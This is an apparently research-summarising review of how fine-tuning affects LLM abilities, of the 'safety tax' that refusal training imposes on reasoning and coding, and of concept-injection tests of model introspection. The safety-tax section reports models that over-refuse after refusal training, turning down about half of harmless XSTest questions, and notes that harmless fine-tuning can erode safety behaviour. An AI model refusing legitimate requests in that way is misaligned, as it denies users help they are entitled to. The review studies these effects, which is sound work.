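A base model has more to gain from post-training than an assistant does. The base version of Qwen2.5 32B scored 64.4% on Harmon and colleagues' mathematics questions, after correction for guessing, and the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 91.4%. The assistant version went from 80.0% to 87.8% after training on s1.1, another small reasoning set. The final scores were fairly close, but the base model gained 27 points and the assistant gained about 8.

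This probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two large studies. Much of the gain that Harmon and colleagues found came from the step that trains a model to use its existing knowledge. The seven models that Thede and colleagues trained had already been through that step, so further training could improve them only a little but could do a lot of damage. The law publisher is in the same position as Thede and colleagues, because it also starts from a finished assistant.

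The starting point doesn't determine the result, however. The psychology models started from base versions and still got worse at mathematics. Among models that started as assistants, results ranged from OpenThinker2 32B, which lost 2.9% of all questions and gained 5.3%, to the 14-billion-weight Nemotron coding model, which lost 14.9% and gained 5.8%. Harmon and colleagues suggest that OpenThinker benefited from training on a wider range of subjects, but they found no single factor that explained the results of large-scale training on assistants.

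Some models may also score well because they changed very little. After reinforcement learning, INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, went from right to wrong on 1.3% of the questions and from wrong to right on 1.4%. It also barely improved on the mathematics benchmarks that the training was meant to improve. When a model changes this little, low forgetting doesn't show how robust its capabilities are.

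### Model family and size

The evidence that model family matters is strong, because the legal comparison held the data and training settings fixed. Qwen kept its knowledge, reasoning and style nearly intact but lost multilingual performance. Gemma did roughly the reverse, and Llama got worse at almost everything. The cause is unknown, because the families differ in pretraining data, earlier post-training and design. Each family average also covers only two or three models.

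Losses vary much less consistently with model size. In Harmon and colleagues' instruction-tuned Qwen models, the total share of questions lost fell from 8.5% in the smallest, with 3 billion weights, to 6.7% in the largest, with 32 billion. Losses in logic fell from 10.9% to 4.6%. But losses in knowledge rose from 6.8% in the smallest model to 23.4% in the one with 14 billion weights, then dropped to 15.3% in the largest. Knowledge was therefore less fragile than logic in the smallest model but far more fragile in the larger ones.

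Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation between model size and loss for most capabilities. The clearest exception was citation, where smaller models lost more. Mathematics losses were largest in the small and medium models, and in the psychology study the smallest model also lost more on GSM8K than the 14-billion-weight model. By contrast, Harmon and colleagues report that Yun Luo and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned models of 1 to 7 billion weights on a series of tasks and found that larger models forgot more. Developers therefore can't assume that a bigger assistant will be safer to fine-tune.

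### Prompt format

The prompt format used in a test can change the measured loss of ability even when the training is the same. The coding models that Harmon and colleagues found adding code to plain answers appeared to have forgotten far more when tested with chat prompts meant for assistants than with prompts containing solved examples. The chat prompts partly measured whether the models would still give plain answers, while the prompts with solved examples came closer to measuring what the models knew.

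Format also explains some of the worst results among specialised models. The Nemotron coding models gave numbers in place of letters and often embedded their answers in Python code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct lost 21.4% of all questions, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. These defects matter to anyone using the models, but they are poor evidence about whether fine-tuning damages logic more easily than knowledge.

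This problem affects CapTrack less on question-answering tests, because a judge model checks answers that don't fit the expected pattern. The mathematics losses it reports are therefore harder to attribute to answer format. If anything, comparing the two large studies understates the difference in mathematics, because the study that found gains graded format more strictly.

### Coding compared with reasoning

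Neither large study reports results that let us compare coding directly with reasoning. Harmon and colleagues included multiple-choice questions about computer science, but no test that required a model to write a program. Thede and colleagues used two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, but averaged the results with those from tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Their reasoning score combines SuperGPQA with competition mathematics problems, so both scores include mathematics.

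For the Llama models, reasoning fell by 8.2% and the group that contains coding fell by 4.3%. This doesn't establish that reasoning is about twice as fragile as coding, because the group also includes factual knowledge, and most of its decline came from mathematics and code. If factual knowledge made up a third of the average and didn't change, mathematics and code together would have fallen by about 6.5%. Depending on how that decline was divided between them, coding could have fallen by less than reasoning or by more.

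Coding and mathematics are also scored differently. A program passes only if it runs and satisfies every test, so a small change in how the model presents its code could make a correct solution fail. In mathematics, the judge can still accept a correct answer in an unusual format. Some of the measured coding loss could therefore come from changes in format, unlike the mathematics loss.

In the legal study, mathematics and coding tended to suffer in the same models. Both declined in Llama and Gemma under supervised fine-tuning but held up in Qwen. They differed in smaller ways. Mathematics losses were concentrated in the small and medium models and partly reversed when DPO followed, while coding losses showed no clear relation to model size and recovered less consistently.

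Training a model on either coding or reasoning doesn't reliably protect the other. After extra pretraining on code, the Qwen model with 7 billion weights went from right to wrong on 7.4% of the mathematics questions and from wrong to right on 3.2%. Its gains and losses on logic were about equal. Training on code can also damage reasoning on coding tasks, as it did in the model trained on code with empty reasoning blocks.

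So far there is no good evidence that coding is consistently more or less fragile than reasoning. Part of the missing comparison would be easy to make, because Thede and colleagues have published their test suite. A developer could run it before and after fine-tuning and report the two programming benchmarks separately from the reasoning ones.

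## What safety training costs reasoning and coding

The law publisher would also want its assistant to refuse some requests, such as help with forging a will. Teaching it to refuse takes another round of fine-tuning, which can weaken other abilities just as the legal training did. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues raised the possibility that aligned models are weaker than unaligned ones, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Yong Lin and colleagues later measured this "alignment tax" in models trained with human feedback and found losses in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). The best remedy they tried was to merge the weights of different versions of a model.

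More recent studies have concentrated on models that write out long chains of reasoning, and on the "safety tax" that such models pay. The survey defines this tax as a sacrifice that safety fine-tuning inevitably makes, so it rules out by definition any safety training that costs nothing. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a definition that leaves the question open:

safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

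A fall from 80 to 73 is a tax of 7 points, and any rise is a tax of zero.

### A reasoning model before and after safety training

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that another team had made by training a Qwen assistant on worked solutions. The researchers safety-trained it with supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, going through the examples five times and adjusting all the model's weights.

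They tried two safety datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed passage of reasoning and an immediate refusal. SafeChain, which another team had collected from a larger DeepSeek model, includes a long chain of reasoning about each request before the answer. That team reported that training on SafeChain could even improve reasoning on some tests.

Huang and colleagues measured reasoning on 30 competition problems (AIME 2024), a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500). For harmfulness, they put 1,000 new harmful questions to each model and had a moderation model count the harmful answers. All the figures are percentages:

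| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the assistant it was trained from. SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by 7 points, compared with 31 for DirectRefusal, but removed only about half of the harmful answers. The AIME results are coarse, since a fall from 40% to 30% means three fewer correct answers, but DirectRefusal's losses on the two larger tests are far too big to be chance.

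Huang and colleagues concluded that this kind of training seems to involve an unavoidable trade-off between safety and reasoning, but one of their results doesn't fit. When they trained the LIMO reasoning model on the SafeChain examples, its GPQA score fell by 8 points while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model got worse at reasoning without becoming safer, so a trade-off with safety can't explain the loss.

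Every safety example in the experiment was a harmful question, so the training never rewarded the model for solving a problem or answering an innocent request, as developers' training normally would. DeepSeek's published account of its R1 model, which inspired the experiment, describes a final stage meant to improve harmlessness and refine reasoning at the same time.

### Refusing harmless questions

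Training on refusals alone can teach a model to refuse too much. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, on DirectRefusal. They then tested it on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. A lawyer's question about defences to a murder charge would be one example. The model answered all of the harmless questions before the safety training and only half of them afterwards.

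Accuracy on mathematics fell even more, from 81.4% to 10.2% on MATH-500. When Xie and colleagues read the XSTest answers, they found the model repeating stock phrases from its training, such as "I should not answer this question". They think the same phrases explain why its answers to the mathematics problems overlapped so little with the original model's. If so, the habit of repeating these phrases accounts for part of the fall. They did not report how many of the mathematics answers were refusals, or whether starting the answers for the model would restore its accuracy.

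Refusal takes very little training. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely from 38% to 89%, and 1,000 examples raised it to 99.5%. Xie and colleagues interpret this as activating knowledge that the model already had. Zheng and colleagues, who restored refusals in a Llama model with ten examples, interpret their result the same way. But the ten DirectRefusal examples also made the model refuse about half of the harmless XSTest questions, so they may have taught it to refuse in general rather than to recognise harm.

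### Rewording the safety data

Another model or a person usually writes the reasoning and answers in safety data. Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage came from how much this material differs from the target model's own writing. In their method, distribution-grounded refinement, the target model rewrites each passage of safety reasoning in its own words, then each answer. If a rewritten passage runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, they use the original instead. They then train the model on the resulting examples with the same settings as before.

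They tested this with DirectRefusal and two other sets of about 1,000 examples, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. The reasoning in STAR-1 is based on written safety policies, and the reasoning in R1-ACT follows three fixed steps to assess harm. Before safety training, the model s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, reworded | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, reworded |
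|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewording prevented 77% of the reasoning loss with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and 20% with STAR-1, and the models remained about as safe. The harmful questions were the same in both versions, so the way the examples were written caused much of the loss. But reasoning was still 9 to 16 points below its original level, and rewording helped least with STAR-1, which had done the least damage. The result was similar with the 32-billion-weight model, where reasoning fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal data and to 60.1% with the reworded data.

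It is less clear why rewording helps. Xie and colleagues argue that it keeps the model close to its original way of writing, and they show that reasoning accuracy correlates with the similarity between the new model's answers and the original's. But they measured similarity on answers to MATH-500 problems. A model that has stopped solving those problems will answer them differently, so the correlation would appear whatever had caused the loss. Rewording also replaces DirectRefusal's fixed passage with more varied ones, and that variety might help even if a different model wrote the passages.

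The loss disappeared when the researchers used a form of LoRA. With this method, training on the reworded DirectRefusal data raised safe responses to 98.7% and left the average reasoning score at 59.2%, slightly above its starting point. The original wording barely changed either score under the same settings, so this test can't show how much reasoning the rewording preserved. It does show that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without a measurable loss in reasoning, although the researchers didn't report how often this version refused harmless ones.

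### Safety data from the model itself

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, separate the change that safety requires from the change that comes from the choice of examples. Take one prompt, and let *p* be the original model's probabilities for every possible answer. Let α be the probability that its answer is safe, and let *p*⁺ be its probabilities once the unsafe answers have been removed and the rest scaled up to add to 1. If training aims for some other distribution of safe answers, *r*, then

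KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −ln α + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺)

The new distribution comes first here, whereas earlier it came second. The first term, −ln α, is the smallest change that can make the answers safe, where α is the probability that the model already answers safely. If the model already responds safely to a harmful request 40% of the time, this term is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The second term is zero when the training examples are the model's own safe answers, and grows as the examples differ more from those answers. Nearly every answer to a mathematics problem is safe, so α is close to 1 and the required change is close to zero.

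In principle, then, making a model safe requires almost no change to how it does mathematics. But the equation describes only the answers that training aims for. Learning to refuse harmful requests could still disrupt mathematics because the two share weights.

Lee and colleagues train a model to be safe using its own answers. They tell a frozen copy of the model that each harmful prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then use a separate classifier to discard unsafe responses. The model trains on the remaining responses, without the added instruction, and on its own answers to harmless prompts. In Qwen3-4B, harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while the average reasoning score rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. In a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights, harmful answers fell from 52.3% to 27.1%, and the reasoning score stayed at about 68%.

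The higher reasoning scores may not reflect better reasoning. Each of the six kinds of safety training in the comparison raised Qwen3-8B's GPQA score by 7 to 11 points. Safety examples are unlikely to teach graduate-level science, so the original model was probably losing points for some other reason, such as the format of its answers.

Lee and colleagues ran two further experiments on the form of the training data. In the first, they removed the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless prompts. The 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model's average reasoning score fell from 67.6% to 64.1%, and the model also became less safe. In the second, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on data from a DeepSeek model of similar size. Qwen's average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, from about 65% to about 42%. This is well below the DeepSeek model's 54%, so Qwen didn't just drop to the level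 of the model it was imitating.

### How much of the cost comes from the form of the data

These results make it unlikely that most of the loss reported in *Safety Tax* came from safety itself. The studies changed who wrote the examples, how they were worded and whether the refusals included reasoning, and each change altered the size of the loss. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* supports this conclusion, because the format of the examples caused the damage there too.

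How the model is trained also matters. Lee and colleagues also trained their seven models on DirectRefusal, using LoRA and a lower learning rate than Huang and colleagues used. The largest loss in average reasoning was under 5 points, compared with 31 in *Safety Tax*. SafeChain did more damage than DirectRefusal in three of the four Qwen models, the opposite of what *Safety Tax* found. The losses may be smaller partly because the training accomplished less. In Qwen3-8B, DirectRefusal only lowered the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 35% to 24%, and the model refused 38% of the harmless XSTest questions.

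Nobody has shown that the cost is always avoidable. Under full fine-tuning, even the reworded data left a loss of at least 8 points. Researchers could directly measure the cost of learning to refuse by training one copy of a model on refusals and another on harmless answers of the same length and style, from the same source. Any extra loss in the first copy would be the cost of learning to refuse.

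### Rewarding safety and reasoning together

Sun, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of training a model to imitate a large set of safe answers. Their method, SAVeR², starts with a brief warm-up on 100 examples. The model then writes its own responses to harmful prompts, and GPT-4o scores each one on whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether anything in the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. The same training includes mathematics, coding and general questions, and rewards correct answers and programs that pass their tests.

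At each step, the method compares the weight changes that would improve safety with those that would improve reasoning. Training follows the gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change the weights. If the safety gradient *g*ₛ points partly against the reasoning gradient *g*ᵣ, the method removes the conflicting part:

new *g*ₛ = *g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ

Suppose that *g*ᵣ is (1, 0) and *g*ₛ is (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6, so the new safety gradient is (0, 0.8), which no longer opposes the reasoning gradient. This protection is exact only for very small steps, and it depends on the reasoning problems in the current batch.

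Safety training raised the average safety score of a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights from 44.0% to 92.8%. The model's average score across mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%. In the versions with 1.5 and 14 billion weights, that average rose by about 1.5 and 0.5 points respectively. Safety training therefore lowered these averages little or not at all.

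SAVeR² provides weaker evidence about the form of safety data than the rewording experiment does, because it also trains the model on the abilities it is meant to preserve. Practice on mathematics and code could offset damage the safety training still caused. When Sun, Liu and colleagues left out the general reasoning problems, the 7-billion-weight model's MATH-500 accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.6%, and a coding score fell from 33.7% to 30.1%. Without the gradient correction, the same scores were 90.6% and 32.5%.

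### Few results for coding

Results for coding after safety training are scarce. Neither *Safety Tax* nor the studies of reworded and self-generated data report a test of writing programs. *SAVeR²* does, using HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 recent competition problems. The table gives the results for three kinds of safety training, including reinforcement learning with a single score for whether the response is safe:

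| DeepSeek model and safety training | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B: none | 92.8 | 39.8 | 89.6 |
| 7B: STAR-1 | 90.4 | 36.1 | 83.5 |
| 7B: single safety score | 91.8 | 34.9 | 84.8 |
| 7B: SAVeR² | 93.1 | 33.7 | 90.2 |
| 14B: none | 94.0 | 50.0 | 88.4 |
| 14B: STAR-1 | 88.6 | 45.8 | 79.9 |
| 14B: single safety score | 92.8 | 49.4 | 89.0 |
| 14B: SAVeR² | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.2 |

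In a model with 7 billion weights, coding at first seems more fragile than mathematics. Sun, Liu and colleagues report results for seven kinds of training, and after each one the model's LiveCodeBench score fell further than its MATH-500 score. SAVeR², which they say effectively eliminates the safety tax, reduced the number of problems the model solved from 66 to 56.

The seven comparisons all use the same starting score, though, so if the original model scored high on LiveCodeBench by chance, every method would seem to have damaged coding. With 166 problems, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 4 points. The pattern also doesn't hold across model sizes. The 14-billion-weight model's LiveCodeBench score rose after SAVeR², and the smallest model's score stayed level or rose after six of the seven kinds of training. The two coding tests don't always agree either, since the 7-billion-weight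 model's HumanEval score rose slightly after SAVeR².

STAR-1 gives the clearest sign that safety training can harm coding. HumanEval scores fell by 6 points in one model and 8.5 in the other. Mathematics scores also fell in both, by 2 and 5 points. These results come from a single family of models and don't establish that safety training harms coding more than reasoning.

### When harmless fine-tuning weakens safety

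Training a model to reason can also make it less safe. In *Safety Tax*, training the Qwen assistant to reason raised its rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% before any safety training began. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, say that fine-tuning is known to weaken safety behaviour, even when the data contain nothing harmful. They also found surprising variation in the measured effect after trivial changes to the training set-up. The law publisher would therefore need to test its assistant's refusals again after the legal training, and one test might not be enough.

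Some apparent losses of safety are losses of capability. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small assistants on harmless tasks. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights often answered safety questions with a single letter too. An automated judge labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no help to anyone planning harm. The version that did best on the science task had a measured harmful-answer rate of 49%, compared with 27% for the original model. Results also depended on the safety benchmark used. After training on school mathematics, a Llama model looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings by how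 well the model learns its new task, and always check that its answers to safety questions still make sense.

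## What tests of introspection measure

A grader can mark a program by running it. Marking a model's report about its own internal state is harder, because the grader has to know what the state was. A model that says it is thinking about bread may be describing its activations or imitating people in its training data who describe their thoughts. Concept injection, which Lindsey first published in October 2025, addresses this by putting a known concept into the model and checking whether the model reports it.

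### Concept injection, step by step

The researcher first needs numbers that stand for the concept. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations at one layer just before the reply began, and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The difference is a concept vector:

*v* = *h*(bread) − average *h*(other words)

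If activations had only three numbers, with (2, 5, 1) for "bread" and an average of (2, 1, 3) for the other words, subtracting the average would give the vector (0, 4, −2). Real activations have thousands of numbers.

The researcher then starts a new conversation that has nothing to do with bread, and adds the vector to the activations at the same layer:

new *h* = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the injection. In the example, setting α to 2 adds (0, 8, −4) to every token from just before the question to the end of the reply. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

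A second language model judges the reply. To count as a success, the reply must be coherent, claim to detect an injected thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes replies in which the model could have inferred the injection from words it had already written. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injection.

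Lindsey tested 50 words chosen at random. Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, so its actual false positive rate is unlikely to be above about 3%.

Weak injections usually went unreported, while very strong ones produced garbled text or a model that talked only about the concept. Sometimes the model denied the injection while clearly showing its influence, for example by adding that the ocean remained calm. The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and simply asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

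### Detecting an injection and naming the concept

The 20% figure combines detecting an injection with naming the concept. Naming is weaker evidence of introspection, because adding the bread vector makes the model more likely to say "bread" whatever the question. A model that began "I am thinking about" could finish the sentence correctly without detecting anything about its own state. It could not use the same route to answer whether there was an injection, because the bread vector has no obvious connection with the idea of being injected.

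*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measures detecting an injected concept and naming it separately. To test naming alone, the researchers start the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish it. In one experiment with 100 concepts, Gemma 3 27B reported 39.5% of injections when free to answer either way, but named 57.7% of the concepts when its answer began with "Yes". So it could name many concepts whose injection it would have denied.

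Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found the opposite imbalance in larger open models. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and let both answer freely. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections but named 13.9% of the concepts, while Llama detected 31.7% and named 12.9%. These rates exclude incoherent replies, which Lindsey counted as failures, so they aren't directly comparable with the 20% for Opus 4.1.

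When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with access to the content of an injection should make wrong guesses related to it, but that Qwen and Llama guess common, concrete words instead. Their grading weakens this argument, because the judge counted any related word as correct, so only unrelated words could count as wrong. But the models were rarely right even under this lenient grading.

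Their other experiments provide better evidence that detection and naming are separate. In one, they replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the concept word itself, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by no more than 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection before the reply began. Qwen detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Correct names also came later in its replies than wrong ones. With injection at layer 35, "apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct names after about 43.

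Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and that continued injection then pushes some of their guesses towards the right word.

### The yes-bias objection

Injecting a large vector disturbs much of what a model does afterwards, and could make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. A model with this bias would appear to detect injections without having any information about them.

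In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found such a bias in Llama 3.1 8B, a small assistant. They measured the model's preference for "YES" over "NO" by subtracting the logit for "NO" from the logit for "YES". A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. Without an injection, the difference was −3.96, which corresponds to a 2% chance of "YES" if those are the only two answers. A strong injection at the first layer raised the difference by an average of 3.19, to −0.77, which corresponds to a chance of about 32%. After adjusting for the model's usual preference for "NO", they measured a detection accuracy of 97.3%.

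They then repeated the injections while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The preference for "YES" rose by 3.22, slightly more than it had for the question about injection. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at 0.999, so the bias toward "YES" explained all the apparent detection.

The same control gives a different result in larger models. Lindsey found that injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias in Qwen or Llama when they asked 20 plain questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole.

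Their results were less reassuring when they worded the control questions more like the question about injection. They told Qwen that on half of the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, then injected an unrelated concept. At one setting, Qwen claimed to feel hands 29% of the time and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. While Qwen was under injection, they also showed it a transcript of the experiment with another model and asked whether that model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often as when asked about itself.

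At layers 20 to 35 and the higher injection strengths, Qwen reported injections more often than it answered yes to any of these control questions. A bias toward answering yes therefore doesn't explain all of its success there, but it could explain most of the detection rate at a layer where nobody has run such controls.

### Locating the altered sentence

Hahami and colleagues also devised a test called sentence localization, in which a bias toward answering yes doesn't help the model. They show the model ten short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and inject a concept only into the tokens of one. They begin the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE" and take the number from 1 to 10 with the highest logit as its choice. A bias that raised all ten logits equally would leave their order unchanged. They also move the injection through all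 ten positions, so a model that only preferred certain sentences or numbers would score no better than chance, which is 10%.

Llama 3.1 8B, which had not really detected injections when asked the yes-or-no question, located the altered sentence with up to 88% accuracy. It was most accurate when the injection was in the first few layers, and no better than chance from layer 11 onwards. In a related test with two sentences, it identified the one with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

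Hahami and colleagues examined the model's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, to see how the model did this. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 heads in the next layer shifted their attention most towards the altered sentence. They suggest that the model relies on the same general mechanisms that process ordinary text rather than on a special circuit for introspection.

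If that is right, a sentence might attract the same attention just because it contained a strange word. Localization shows that the model can use information about where a disturbance occurred, but it does not show that the model represents the disturbance as something in its own processing.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that existing tests don't establish introspection in a strong sense. Their argument about concept injection has five premises:

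1. Introspection requires *privileged access*, meaning that the model's report must depend on internal states beyond what the input alone reveals.
2. It also requires *second-order computation*, meaning that the report must come from a representation about another of the model's representations, such as "my normal processing was altered".
3. Concept injection satisfies the requirement of privileged access, because the input text is the same with and without the injection.
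4. In the original experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so correct answers can't show which of them the model is tracking.
5. Even a model that tracked alterations specifically might do so without second-order computation.

A simple program illustrates the fifth premise. It prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be highly accurate, and the internal state would cause them, but the program would have no representation of its own processing.

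Some other tests don't even establish privileged access. Li Ji-An and colleagues gave models labelled example sentences and asked them to predict labels calculated from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the model's initial representation of each word, before later layers had processed it. The probe predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. A model could therefore have predicted the labels from features the sentences shared.

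The second premise is the most disputable. Some philosophers hold that people infer what is in their own minds, much as they do with other people's, and on that view a model might not need a dedicated way of representing its own states. But Lindsey similarly requires that a model register a fact about its state internally instead of just putting the state into words, and acknowledges that the injection experiments provide only indirect evidence of this.

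### The gaslight experiment

Singh and colleagues added trials with a "gaslight" prompt to test whether models detect injections or just anything unusual. In these trials they injected nothing, but put about twenty sentences before the question telling the model, for example, that it was obsessed with sushi and had to mention it in every response. A model that detects only injections should answer that there was none.

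The table shows how often three of the models reported an injection when they could choose only between an injection and nothing:

| Model | Nothing done | Real injection | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which reproduced the original result most clearly, also took many gaslight prompts for injections.

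That mistake is understandable when only two answers are available, because a model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi might reasonably answer that someone had put a thought into its mind. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B classified 40.2% of real injections correctly and 37.6% as prompt manipulations. It classified 17.3% of the gaslight trials as injections, 27.7% as prompt manipulations, and the rest as trials in which nothing had happened.

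These answers are slight evidence that Llama can distinguish a real injection from a gaslight prompt. When it reported some kind of interference, it chose injection 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a gaslight prompt. It was far from reliable, and its answers to real injections varied widely between concepts.

The choice of layer limits how far the result applies. Singh and colleagues searched for the setting at which each model detected injections most accurately, and for Llama 3.1 70B this was layer 2 of 80. An injection that early may act much like a change to the words themselves, which could explain why the model confused the two. Opus 4.1 did best with injections two-thirds of the way through its layers, but they couldn't repeat their test on it because they had no access to its activations. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient,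 not that models lack the ability.

### Evidence against a single yes-promoting direction

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* answers one version of the yes-bias objection in detail. On this version, some direction in the model's activations promotes "yes", and a model detects whichever concepts have vectors that happen to point that way. The researchers tested this on Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. They separated 242 concepts that the model detected at least 32% of the time from 258 that it detected less often, and calculated the average difference between the two groups' vectors. This gave them a direction, *d*, of length 1, and they divided each concept vector into the part along it and a remainder, *r*:

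*v* = (*v* · *d*) *d* + *r*

For the bread vector (0, 4, −2) and the direction *d* = (0, 1, 0), the part along *d* is (0, 4, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0, −2).

This direction, *d*, carries only part of the signal. When the researchers exchanged the parts along *d* between easily and poorly detected concepts, detection of the easy concepts fell from 66.1% to 39.0%, and detection of the difficult ones rose from 8.8% to 34.2%. When they exchanged the remainders instead, detection fell to 44.4% for the easy concepts and rose to 32.8% for the difficult ones. If *d* carried the whole signal, the first exchange would have made the easy concepts as hard to detect as the difficult ones, and the second would have had no effect.

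In a second test, the researchers took pairs of concept vectors and injected both *A* − *B* and *B* − *A*. These point in opposite directions, so if detection depended on a single line, and one pushed the model towards "yes", the other would push it away. The model detected both in 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts and 3.2% of the pairs of difficult ones.

The researchers also looked for the parts of the model responsible for detection. They used a tool that breaks a layer's output into features, which are recurring patterns that often have a recognisable meaning. Switching off the 200 features that most promoted "yes" hardly changed detection. The features that most promoted "no" mattered much more. They are normally active, and an injection makes them less active. When the researchers restored 200 of them to their usual levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5%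 to 10.1%.

This is strong evidence against a single direction that promotes "yes" in Gemma, but a general bias could take another form. If injections in many directions weaken the features behind a default "no", they might also weaken the model's "no" to other questions. Only control questions can rule that out, and their results differ between models. The Gemma finding also doesn't overturn the one for Llama 3.1 8B, where a bias toward "yes" explained the whole result.

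These experiments don't resolve Singh and colleagues' objection either, because they compare injections with ordinary processing and not with unusual prompts. A circuit that responded to anything odd would respond to injections in many directions, as this one does. Singh and colleagues tested the same model, Gemma 3 27B, and it reported an injection far more often after gaslight prompts than after real injections. However, they injected at layer 8, while *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* mostly uses layer 37, so nobody yet knows whether Gemma can distinguish gaslight prompts from injections at layer 37.

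### What "fragile" would mean for each test

Suppose the law publisher tests its assistant's introspection before and after the legal training. Beforehand, the assistant reports 40 of 100 injections and never reports one that didn't happen. It also picks out the altered sentence from ten in 80 of 100 trials. Afterwards, it reports only 4 injections but still finds the altered sentence 79 times. Its introspection is very fragile as measured by the yes-or-no test, but the training hardly affects its ability to locate the altered sentence.

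The assistant still has usable information about the disturbance, so the legal training may only have suppressed its reports. A gap between the two tests is plausible, since Llama 3.1 8B showed one without any such training. *Me, Myself, and π* similarly found that models that did well on one test of predicting their own behaviour did not reliably do well on others.

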